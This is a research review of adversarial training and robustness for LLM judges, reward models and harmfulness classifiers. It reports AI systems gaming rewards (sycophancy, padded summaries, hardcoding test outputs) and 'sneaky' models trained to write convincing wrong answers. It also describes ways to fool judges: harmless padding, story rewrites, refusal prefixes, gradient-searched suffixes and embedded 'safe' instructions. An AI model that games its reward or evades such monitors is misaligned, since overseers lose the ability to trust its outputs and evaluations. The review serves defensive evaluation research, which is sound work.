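If an attacker can find new flaws in a hardened judge, the judge can be trained against those flaws, and the attacker can then be trained against the new judge. Adv-RM ran this loop for two rounds, and Li and colleagues could have used their second search to start another round for their judges. The best evidence that longer loops work comes from OpenAI, where newly trained attackers needed more and more training to fool each round's verifier, and sometimes failed altogether. Researchers on later projects report more accurate judges and better policies, but they rarely tested the finished judge against attacks from outside the loop.

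### How the loop works and how it fails

The attacker is usually a language model that earns a reward when the judge accepts its bad work, while the judge earns one for correct verdicts. Developers train one while the other stays fixed, then swap. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes a version for reward models in which the policy is the attacker. The developer fits the reward model to all the human judgments collected so far, trains the policy to maximize the reward model's score, and repeats.

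A developer could also tell a model to be deceptive. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed instructions to defend wrong answers to difficult science questions, and the verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 6.1% of those answers. The rate was 9.1% when Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model. In neither case did the attacker learn from its failures.

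As with Adv-RM, the attacker may keep repeating one reliable trick, so the judge learns little from each round. When the attacker switches to a new trick, the judge may lose its resistance to the old one. The judge can also become too strict if most of its training examples are bad answers.

The hardest problem is knowing which responses are bad. If the attacker writes a correct solution that is mislabeled as wrong, training teaches the judge to reject good work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other may settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

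### OpenAI's prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used grade-school math problems, where a program can check the final answer. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores them. The prompt assigns the prover either a helpful role, writing correct solutions, or a sneaky role, writing wrong solutions that look correct.

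The prover's reward depends on how the verifier's score for a solution compares with the average for its batch. If a sneaky solution scores 1.2 above average, the reward is 1.2 if the answer is wrong and −1.2 if it is right. For a helpful solution, the signs are reversed. Any solution that scores below average gets −1, so the prover first learns to convince the verifier.

Each round starts with a fresh copy of the verifier, which trains on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds. Including the older solutions helps the verifier keep detecting the tricks those provers used. Half of all the solutions are correct, which makes the verifier less likely to reject everything.

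To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers that had only the sneaky role or no role. They tried three rewards, two of which differed from the one used in the loop. After the first round, verifiers with about a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted all three attacks for the full 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the compute remained exploitable by two of the attacks until the last of the five rounds, although the attacks took longer as the rounds went on.

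A verifier as large as the prover stopped becoming more robust from round to round, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Training became unstable when the verifier was one ten-thousandth the size of the prover.

These attackers were new but similar to the ones in the training loop, since they came from the same model family and were trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning. Kirchner and colleagues note that a fuller test would include other standard attacks, such as those that use the verifier's parameters.

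The choice of reward also mattered. In one variant, the prover got the verifier's score if its answer fitted its role and a fixed penalty otherwise. With this reward, the verifier became easier to fool between the first round and the third. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

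Another variant had no roles and rewarded the prover only for a high score, much like ordinary policy training. Reward hacking generally took longer to appear with each round. But when the researchers attacked these verifiers using the other two rewards, robustness had improved only in some cases.

Training the sneaky prover and the verifier requires known answers, because the prover's reward depends on its solution being wrong and the verifier's labels depend on which solutions are correct. Kirchner and colleagues had an answer for every training problem. They expect the method to be less useful where answers are too hard or expensive to collect, and they didn't test whether training a verifier on mathematics makes it more robust on other subjects.

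The training also made the policy less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to get the right answer. Kim and Lee avoid this loss by training one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. In their tests with small models, accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after, while their version of the original method reached only 22.3%. The sneaky rewriter needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but they stopped after two rounds and didn't try an outside attacker.

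### Judges that check each step

A mathematical solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so some researchers train judges to check individual steps. The attacker then introduces a mistake into a correct step.

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning judge and its attacker in turn. Both players start as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the judge writes a short analysis before its verdict. The attacker alters a step in a solution. To check that the altered step is wrong, a third model tries to finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step is used in the game only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does.

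The judge's average accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of steps labeled by people, rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after one round. In a second round, the attacker fooled the improved judge only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered accuracy to 72.0%, apparently because the judge won too often to learn much from them. Chen and colleagues then had the new attacker play the original judge, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training on both rounds' games raised accuracy to 77.7%.

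The averages hide large changes in strictness. The next table shows these changes for two other sets of human-labeled steps. DeltaBench contains long reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1.

| Judge | PRM800K: correct steps accepted | PRM800K: errors caught | DeltaBench: correct steps accepted | DeltaBench: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
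| After round 1 | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| After round 2 | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

On PRM800K, the judge became too strict after the first round and recovered after the second. On DeltaBench, its average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but it also became more lenient. The share of errors it missed rose from 36% to 47%, which is a step backward for a judge that has to resist manipulation. Chen and colleagues measured how often their attackers fooled the first two judges but didn't measure this for the final one, and they didn't test any attacker from outside the training loop.

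*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses a similar game with two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The attacker gets 1 point for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it rejects, and −1 for a step that is still correct. Both models learn by reinforcement learning, alternating every five updates. Half of the reward model's training examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and past attackers.

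The attacker's mistakes became subtler with training. In one problem, a die's faces change after the first roll. Early on, the attacker miscounted the odd faces. Later it calculated the probability for each of the two cases correctly but took their plain average, although one case is twice as likely as the other. This gives 1/4 instead of the correct 2/9.

To discourage the attacker from repeating one trick, its training includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model and a bonus for varied output. The paper proves that with the penalty, the attacker's best strategy gives every possible step some probability, but this guarantee is weak because the probability can be tiny. The experiments are better evidence that variety helps. A solver guided by the reward model got 91.0% of MATH problems right with the bonus and 86.4% without it.

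Gemma-3-12B scored higher when trained with the finished reward model than with either alternative. It reached 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% with a strong reward model trained without an attacker and 80.0% with a reward for correct final answers alone. On the less familiar questions of JEEBench, the scores were 58.6%, 51.6% and 48.2% respectively. These scores measure correct answers, so the gains can't just be reward hacking. But Gemma wasn't trained to find flaws in the reward model, and the team didn't test the reward model against a new attacker.

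The rules for labeling steps also limit what the reward model can learn from the attacker. A program compares each altered step with the reference solution and requires that no more than about a third of the text has changed. This makes the labels more reliable but excludes gibberish, empty answers and long persuasive arguments. Even within mathematics, the reward model missed a recurring kind of error, in which a solution applies a theorem where its conditions don't hold. The team suspects the attacker rarely managed to write such errors.

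Some other systems train a judge alongside a policy without a model dedicated to attacking the judge. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reward a policy both for correct answers and for reasoning that a judge approves. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 54.0% to 61.3%. They warn that the judge may drift toward approving everything, and partly counter this by rewarding verdicts that agree with the final answer. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge that keeps learning gives better results than a frozen one, but no model is trained to fool it. Neither result measures how well the judge resists manipulation.

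### Adding a detector instead of retraining the judge

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model as it is and train a separate detector, called the Auditor. Its opponent is the Hacker, a language model that looks for responses with undeservedly high rewards. The Hacker's objective is

R + 0.5 · log A − 0.1 · D_KL

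R is the reward model's score, and A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. The last term is the usual KL penalty. A response with A = 1 loses nothing, while one with A = 0.01 loses about 2.3 points.

The Auditor is a small network that takes as input the roughly 4,000 numbers from which the reward model calculates its score, rather than the text itself. Two responses with the same score can have very different internal numbers, so the Auditor may be able to tell them apart.

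The Auditor also needs examples of both kinds. Genuine examples are the preferred responses in human preference data, which the team also checks with measures specific to each task. To pick out exploits from the Hacker's output, the team calculates

(1 − C) · G

G is how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. C compares directions in the reward model's internal numbers. It is 1 if the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does, and 0 if the directions are unrelated. If the rejected response scores 0, the preferred one 1 and the Hacker's 2.5, then G is 1.5. The result is 1.2 when C is 0.2, which suggests an exploit, but only 0.15 when C is 0.9.

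Several features of the training address common problems with training two models in turn. After a warm-up, the Auditor trains only while the Hacker is fooling it, so it can't get too far ahead of the Hacker. A store of 1,000 past responses that the Auditor failed to detect keeps old tricks in its training data. The Hacker trains against a slowly changing average of recent Auditors, which prevents the two from cycling through the same strategies.

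The team then freezes the Auditor and trains an ordinary policy with the reward

R · A^γ

where γ is 2 or 3. On a test set of high-scoring responses, the average A was 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a reward of 0.9 would shrink to about 0.71 at the first value and 0.04 at the second. The formula requires positive rewards, because a small A would bring a negative reward closer to zero and so improve it.

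Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of reward hacking: abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees (sycophancy), writing needlessly long summaries, and passing visible software tests by cheating, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs. The table shows results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length (tokens) | Cheating on code | Working code |
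|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward model ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

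The Auditor reduced all three kinds of hacking the most while keeping nearly all the gain in helpfulness. Results were similar for two other base models. Two further methods, which change how the reward model represents responses, reduced hacking more than the KL penalty but less than retraining on the Hacker's responses.

Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses, which is ordinary adversarial training, achieved 79% of the Auditor's reduction in sycophancy, 85% of its reduction in length and 64% of its reduction in cheating. Its main disadvantage was losing almost 9 points of helpfulness. Beigi and colleagues argue that a policy can eventually get around a reward model retrained once, while the Auditor checks every response throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen at this stage, so a policy might learn to get around it too.

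It's hard to say exactly how accurate the Auditor is. For sycophancy, it has a 0.82 chance of rating a random genuine response above a random exploit, where guessing would give 0.5. Beigi and colleagues also report error rates of 6.8% and 8.6% for the two kinds of mistake. Those rates would imply a chance of at least 0.85, so the two results presumably come from different sets of responses.

### Does the Auditor catch unfamiliar exploits?

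Reward hacking spread between tasks. Training a Hacker only to cheat on code raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training one only on sycophancy raised the share of coding tasks it cheated on from 4.2% to 28.3%.

The Auditor's protection carried over less evenly to problems it wasn't trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut the average summary from 347 tokens to 178, and one trained on length cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. But detection transferred poorly between code and the other two tasks, scoring 0.55 to 0.62, which is close to guessing. The Auditor trained on sycophancy still lowered cheating on code from 61.3% to 48.2%, but a plain KL penalty had lowered it to 47.9% on Llama-2-7B, so much of this benefit may come from weakening the reward in general. Training one Auditor on all three tasks worked almost as well as training a separate one for each, so a developer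 can cover several known problems at once.

Some exploits may escape the Auditor even on familiar tasks. If the people who labeled the preference data liked flattery, a flattering response would differ from the rejected one in the preferred direction, and the filter wouldn't mark it as an exploit. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address faults in the preference data. The method also requires access to the reward model's internal numbers, which outside users of a commercial model usually don't have.

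The finished Auditor faced a new policy that had not been trained to evade it, which is probably an easier test than the original game. When Beigi and colleagues trained a Hacker on the policy's reward, R · A^γ, 44% of its responses were verified exploits, compared with 71% for the usual Hacker, because genuinely good responses also earn a high reward under that formula. A harder test would be to train a new Hacker against the frozen Auditor, as Kirchner and colleagues did when they trained new provers against their finished verifiers.

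## Do trained judges stay reliable on models and styles they have not seen?

A fine-tuned judge learns from the outputs of particular models. Newer models and attackers produce different text, so a judge that does well on familiar text may fail on theirs. In tests on mathematics, judges trained on older models' solutions lost a few points of accuracy on newer models' solutions but still did far better than untrained judges. Classifiers trained to spot harmful responses resisted simple tricks much better than small general-purpose models did, but long stretches of harmless text or a gradient-guided search could still fool some of the classifiers.

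### Newer models and unseen questions

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on solutions from one of two groups of models, an older and a newer one, and tested them on solutions from the other. The older group solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the newer group, which includes some larger models, solved 42% to 50%.

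Each test item pairs a right solution with a wrong one from the same model, so the judge can't rely on differences in style between models. The judge gets credit only if it picks the right solution in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o supplied the explanations and verdicts for training. The judges learned to imitate its correct verdicts, to prefer them to its incorrect ones, or both. For judges trained both ways, the table shows accuracy on questions that weren't in the training data.

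| Base model | Trained on solutions from | Older models' solutions | Newer models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Older models | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Newer models | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | Untrained | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| Ministral-8B | Older models | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Ministral-8B | Newer models | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | Untrained | 40.8% | 38.0% |
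| Mistral-24B | Older models | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-24B | Newer models | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Judges trained on older models' solutions did an average of 3.6 points worse on newer models' solutions across all three training methods. Untrained judges also did 3.5 points worse, so most of the drop probably comes from the newer solutions being harder to judge, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are more difficult to spot.

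The choice of training data still matters. Training judges on solutions from newer models instead of older ones raised their accuracy on newer models' solutions by an average of 4.1 points and lowered it on older models' solutions by 1.1. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, judges trained on older models' responses lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer models' responses.

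Trained judges were also usually less accurate on questions they had not seen. Singh and colleagues tested judges on new solutions, some to questions from the training data and others to new questions. Of the 18 judges trained on mathematics, 17 did worse on the new questions. The average drop was 4.9 points and the largest was 10.2, while untrained judges lost only 0.3 points on average. The new questions therefore weren't much harder, and the trained judges had probably memorized something about the old ones, such as their answers. A developer who tests a judge on questions from its training data will overestimate its accuracy on new questions, even if every response is new.

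Updating an existing judge was less effective than training a new one. Singh and colleagues gave judges trained on older solutions about 1,000 more training steps on newer ones. Accuracy on newer solutions rose by 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, and did not change for Ministral-8B. Training from scratch on newer solutions raised it by 7.0, 4.4 and 4.3 points, respectively. Singh and colleagues describe the continued training more favorably because it narrowed the gap in accuracy between older and newer solutions. But for the two Mistral models, the gap narrowed mainly because accuracy on older solutions fell. Training from scratch took about 2,800 steps, so a longer update might have worked better.

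### Harmful responses in a new style

People try to fool the judges that decide whether a response is harmful, whereas nobody wrote those mathematics solutions to fool a judge. Companies use harmfulness judges to filter chatbot responses, and researchers use them to count successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. Many of these judges are classifiers trained only to detect harmful responses.

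In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four such classifiers on 100 responses, half of which human annotators had labeled harmful. They had a language model rewrite the responses as bullet points, formal news or a story. A new human annotator labeled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels and agreed with them at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had barely changed what was harmful. They also added harmless text to the original responses. The table shows how many harmful responses each classifier missed.

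| Classifier | Original | Story style | Long harmless text after | Harmless text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 28% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 8% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate classifier on the original responses but the easiest to fool with added text. It classified every response as safe under both attacks that added harmless text. Accuracy on ordinary examples was therefore a poor guide to robustness. The test included 50 harmful responses, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

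The HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-13B, showed the opposite pattern. Its developers had tested it under some altered conditions. It held up best against added text but missed three times as many harmful responses when they were written as stories. When Eiras and colleagues made the added harmless text much longer, the classifier missed 94% of harmful responses.

Unlike some other changes of style, bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four classifiers. An instruction in the response asking for a verdict of "safe" had almost no effect on the classifiers, but it worked on a recent 8-billion-parameter model for general-purpose evaluation. This is some evidence that training a judge for one task can teach it to ignore instructions in the text it is grading.

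### Trained classifiers against prompted models

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier more directly with three small general-purpose models. Gao gave these models a short prompt to judge whether a response complied with a harmful request. All four judges graded the same 596 responses, each labeled by three people.

Gao then took the harmful responses that each judge had caught and added harmless text to them in four ways, leaving the harmful part unchanged. The additions included a polite refusal at the start and text presenting the content as fiction. The last column shows how often at least one of the four additions changed the verdict to safe.

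| Judge | Harmful responses caught | Flagged responses that were harmful | Verdicts changed by added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 100% |

A jailbreak's reported success rate would depend heavily on the choice of judge. Humans considered about 45% of the responses harmful, as can be inferred from the figures. The classifier flagged 53%, Phi-3.5-mini 36%, and the two Qwen models 8% and 3%.

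A single refusal sentence changed between 39% and 88% of the general models' verdicts. The models seem to have relied heavily on how a response began, even when harmful content followed. Two human annotators checked 80 of the responses that had fooled a judge and, after resolving five disagreements, agreed that all 80 were harmful. The refusal had also misled one of the annotators in two of those five cases.

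This comparison favors the classifier because its developers built the 596 examples to validate it, while the general models were small, fairly old and used a prompt that Gao hadn't tuned. The result for Qwen2.5-3B also rests on only 16 responses. Still, the difference in resistance to added text is probably too large to come only from the choice of examples.

The classifier was much weaker against an attacker with access to its parameters. Gao used gradients to search for 20 tokens that would make the classifier label a harmful response safe when added to the end of it. The search ran for only 50 steps but succeeded on 21 of 30 responses that the classifier had flagged with high confidence. A search without gradients, which only combined ready-made additions, succeeded on 1 of 15. Gao didn't run the gradient attack on the general models, so it's unclear whether specialized training helps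 or hurts against it.

Researchers can partly correct for a judge's mistakes if they have human labels for similar responses:

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. If the HarmBench classifier, with precision 0.835 and recall 0.974, flags 60% of responses, the corrected rate of harmful responses is 60% × 0.835 / 0.974, or about 51%. Gao recommends multiplying by precision alone, which gives nearly the same result when the judge misses few harmful responses. But an attack can change both precision and recall, and then a correction based on ordinary responses no longer works.

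### Attacks that select the judge's mistakes

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) examined responses that jailbreak attacks had produced from four language models, collecting 6,642 human labels and testing four judges trained to assess such responses. On a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time, many judges did little better than chance. When harmful requests were sent without a jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier was right on as few as 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and up to 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

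Changing the score at which a judge flags a response wouldn't fix this. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing. Its scores therefore contained little information about which responses were harmful.

The coin-flip accuracy in these results doesn't necessarily apply to safety judges in general, because the study included only responses that another judge had already called harmful. Humans agreed with only 22% of those verdicts. The sample therefore leaves out the easy cases that judges correctly call safe, such as plain refusals. If the tested judges tend to make the same mistakes as the first judge, their accuracy on the remaining cases will be low.

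These difficult cases still matter because they're the ones researchers count as successful attacks. Many attacks try prompts until a judge flags a response. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses at random, 100 tries will almost certainly produce a false alarm, and the attack will look successful even though the model never produced anything harmful.

Schwinn and colleagues found that such errors can reverse the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N, which samples many variations of a prompt, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms. Human ratings of harm changed little as attacks continued to optimize their prompts. Researchers can reduce the problem by collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

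Using more judges helped less because they often made the same mistakes. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the other judges got wrong. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

### Where does specialized training help?

Specialized training seems to help most when the harmful or wrong content is still easy to recognize and the attacker only adds a short distraction. This fits the results for the HarmBench classifier, which resisted refusals, and the fine-tuned verifiers, which resisted most new strings without an answer. Such training helps less when the content itself looks unfamiliar.

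Some high scores may come from familiarity with public test data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. The new prompts placed requests in a professional context, so they may also have been harder. This test covered requests rather than responses, but judges of responses also struggle with unfamiliar forms. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 safety classifiers and found that disguising the original request with a simple code or cipher greatly weakened even leading ones. When judging the final responses, two of these leading classifiers had F1 scores of 35% and 30% (100% means no missed harm and no false alarms).

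Judges can also struggle with an unfamiliar definition of harm. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges new safety policies, such as one that treats any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On one dataset, the new policies should have changed over 15% of the verdicts but changed only about 5%. When the researchers replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed any mention of safety, the judges followed the new rules more than twice as well. The judges could apply the new rules, but when the prompt mentioned safety, they tended to fall back on what they had learned about it in training.

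General-purpose models can show this rigidity too. Under an absurd policy that treated only ball sports as unsafe, the Claude models did poorly on genuinely harmful requests, as did two of the three specialized judges. New information helped more than new rules did. When prompts contained slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06.

Larger general models may not reliably catch the harmful responses that a trained judge confidently misses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) includes ten responses that humans labeled harmful but a safety judge had confidently missed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one of them, and the specialized Qwen3Guard caught two. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on responses where the original judge had been unsure, catching eight of nine harmful ones while wrongly flagging 25.8% of the harmless ones. These samples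 are tiny, so the results are only suggestive.

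## Is a judge that reasons before scoring harder to fool?

Reasoning usually makes a judge more accurate, but it protects less reliably against manipulation. It helps most when the judge can check what a response claims. It can make the judge easier to fool when the judge solves the problem itself and then credits a response that contains no answer. In a November 2026 test of recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, notes telling the judge to favor a wrong response rarely worked, with or without reasoning. But rewriting the better response in an angry or sad tone reversed most verdicts.

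### Why reasoning could help or hurt

Suppose a response states that cutting a price from $80 to $60 is a 33% discount. A judge that scores immediately may accept the claim if the response is well written, while one that reasons first can divide 20 by 80, get 25% and reject the claim.

But the response also influences what the judge writes. If the response claims that an official solution confirms the figure of 33%, the judge may repeat this early on and then look for a calculation that fits, such as dividing 20 by 60. Longer reasoning gives the judge more chances to catch the error, but also more chances to justify it.

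Results also depend on where the reasoning comes from, and good results for one kind of judge don't guarantee good results for another. One kind is an ordinary model prompted to think step by step before its verdict. A second is a general reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to write long chains of thought that lead to correct answers, but not necessarily to grade. A third, the reasoning judge in the strict sense, was trained specifically to grade, with a reward for correct verdicts.

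### The same model with and without reasoning

The most favorable evidence comes from *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. These models can answer either immediately or after a period of "thinking", which allows a clean comparison of the two modes with the same parameters.

Thinking raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 10 to 11 points at every model size. For the largest model, the gain was about 19 points on both difficult chat questions and reasoning questions, but only 3.5 points on safety questions. Written grading rules worked better for safety, with 95.3% accuracy compared with 87.7% for thinking.

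Jayarao and colleagues also measured how often the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict after a change that shouldn't matter.

| Test | What changes | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The order of the two responses | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Bandwagon | A sentence claims that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Identity | A sentence names the author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
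| Diversity | A sentence gives the author's demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Distraction | A sentence gives an irrelevant fact about the author | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Verbosity | A language model makes the worse response longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

These tests barely involve an adversary, because nobody searched for text that would fool the judge and four of the tests only add a fixed sentence. The verbosity test is the closest to an attack, since it rewrites a bad response in a way that might raise its grade. Thinking helped most on that test, but the judge still changed about one in six verdicts.

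Much of the improvement on the other tests may come from steadier verdicts in general. The distraction test uses irrelevant sentences about volunteering at an animal shelter, so it roughly measures how often verdicts change for no good reason. The claim about popular opinion lowered consistency by only 2.6 points more than the irrelevant sentence did without thinking, and by 2.0 points more with thinking. Thinking therefore made the judge more consistent, but there's little sign that it made it much better at dismissing false claims of popularity.

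Reasoning helps much less when the judge can see the correct answer. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small judges a reference answer and limited their output to either 10 or 8,192 tokens. Qwen3-4B, which gained over 10 points on RewardBench, gained only 0.25 points here, from 87.56% to 87.81%. Of the 13 judges tested at both lengths, eight did better on mathematics with the short limit, and eight did better on general questions with the long one. Judging answers to common-sense questions often takes more thought than comparing two numbers.

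### Solving the problem instead of grading the response

Reasoning can make a verifier much easier to fool. Zhao and colleagues repeated their test with the ten responses that contain no answer, this time prompting two Qwen2.5 models to think step by step and taking the majority verdict of five attempts. The table shows the average false positive rates.

| Dataset | 7B, immediate | 7B, reasoning and vote | 72B, immediate | 72B, reasoning and vote |
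|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12.8% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 95.5% |
| MATH | 22.1% | 51.6% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| AIME | 3.9% | 4.2% | 54.0% | 38.1% |
| College exam questions | 9.0% | 34.6% | 51.4% | 5.3% |
| NaturalReasoning | 15.2% | 23.9% | 62.3% | 34.5% |
| Average | 12.6% | 40.4% | 66.8% | 50.9% |

Of the three mathematics sets, both reasoning judges made the most mistakes on GSM8K, the easiest, and the fewest on AIME, the hardest. This fits the earlier suspicion that a judge may solve the question itself and ignore the response. A 7-billion-parameter model can solve most school mathematics problems but few competition problems, so it has fewer chances to make this mistake on AIME. General-Verifier made a similar mistake when it filled in missing answers.

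The larger judge improved greatly on the college exam questions, while the smaller one got worse. Perhaps the larger judge more often identified the response as empty while reasoning, but the published rates don't show whether this happened.

A majority vote makes a mistake rarer only if the judge makes it less than half the time. With five independent attempts, a judge that accepts an empty response 30% of the time would accept it by majority about 16% of the time, while one that accepts it 70% of the time would do so about 84% of the time. Zhao and colleagues tested reasoning and voting only together, so part of the increase on GSM8K may come from the vote.

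A model trained to reason did better than these prompted models, but not on every phrase. GPT-o1 had a lower average false positive rate than GPT-4o on all five datasets. The relative gap was smallest on GSM8K, where the rates were 17.6% for GPT-o1 and 21.5% for GPT-4o. But the phrase "Thought process:" fooled GPT-o1 on 34.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 21.1% for GPT-4o. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison within one model.

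### Popular opinion and false authority

False claims about what other people think can also sway reasoning models. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without reasoning training. They also compared Llama-3.3-70B with R1-70B, a version of it trained to imitate R1's reasoning. In one test they added a false claim that most people favor the wrong answer, and in another they cited a false expert source for the wrong answer.

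The table gives average accuracy before and after the manipulation. The preference tests use four sets of response pairs, and the factual tests use multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology.

| Judge | Reasoning model | Preferences, majority claim | Facts, false authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 71% → 39% | 64% → 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 70% → 50% | 84% → 73% |
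| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 74% → 37% | 57% → 43% |
| R1-70B | Yes | 68% → 40% | 57% → 38% |
| GPT-4o | No | 73% → 66% | 65% → 59% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are no more robust to majority claims than non-reasoning models. Their results are slightly more favorable to reasoning than that, since both reasoning models lost less accuracy on preferences than their non-reasoning counterparts. But GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, lost the least by far, so a model's other training seems to matter more than whether it reasons.

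On the factual tests, R1 lost half as much accuracy as V3, but R1-70B lost more than Llama. The results are also noisy. Before any manipulation, R1-70B scored 37% on the mathematics questions in one test and 57% in another, so only the larger differences are worth much attention.

R1's written reasoning partly supports the worry that longer thinking leaves more room for influence. R1 often began with an independent assessment, then considered the claim about popular opinion and gradually changed its criteria to agree with the majority. On one chemistry question, a false citation led it to abandon a correct first judgment. Still, a written chain of thought doesn't always show what caused the verdict.

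Text that merely resembles reasoning can also sway a judge. When Wang and colleagues inserted a phrase like "wait, let me think about it" between two responses, reasoning models chose the later response more often. They also report that reasoning models generally prefer later responses, but reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause. On the preference sets, the non-reasoning model V3 averaged 55% accuracy when the better response came first and 89% when it came second, while the reasoning model R1 averaged 70% and 81%.

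### Instructions hidden in a response

Attackers can also address the judge directly. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built RobustJudge, a test suite whose August 2026 version covers 15 attacks and 13 models. They compared ten of the models on seven attacks and found no consistent advantage for models with stronger reasoning.

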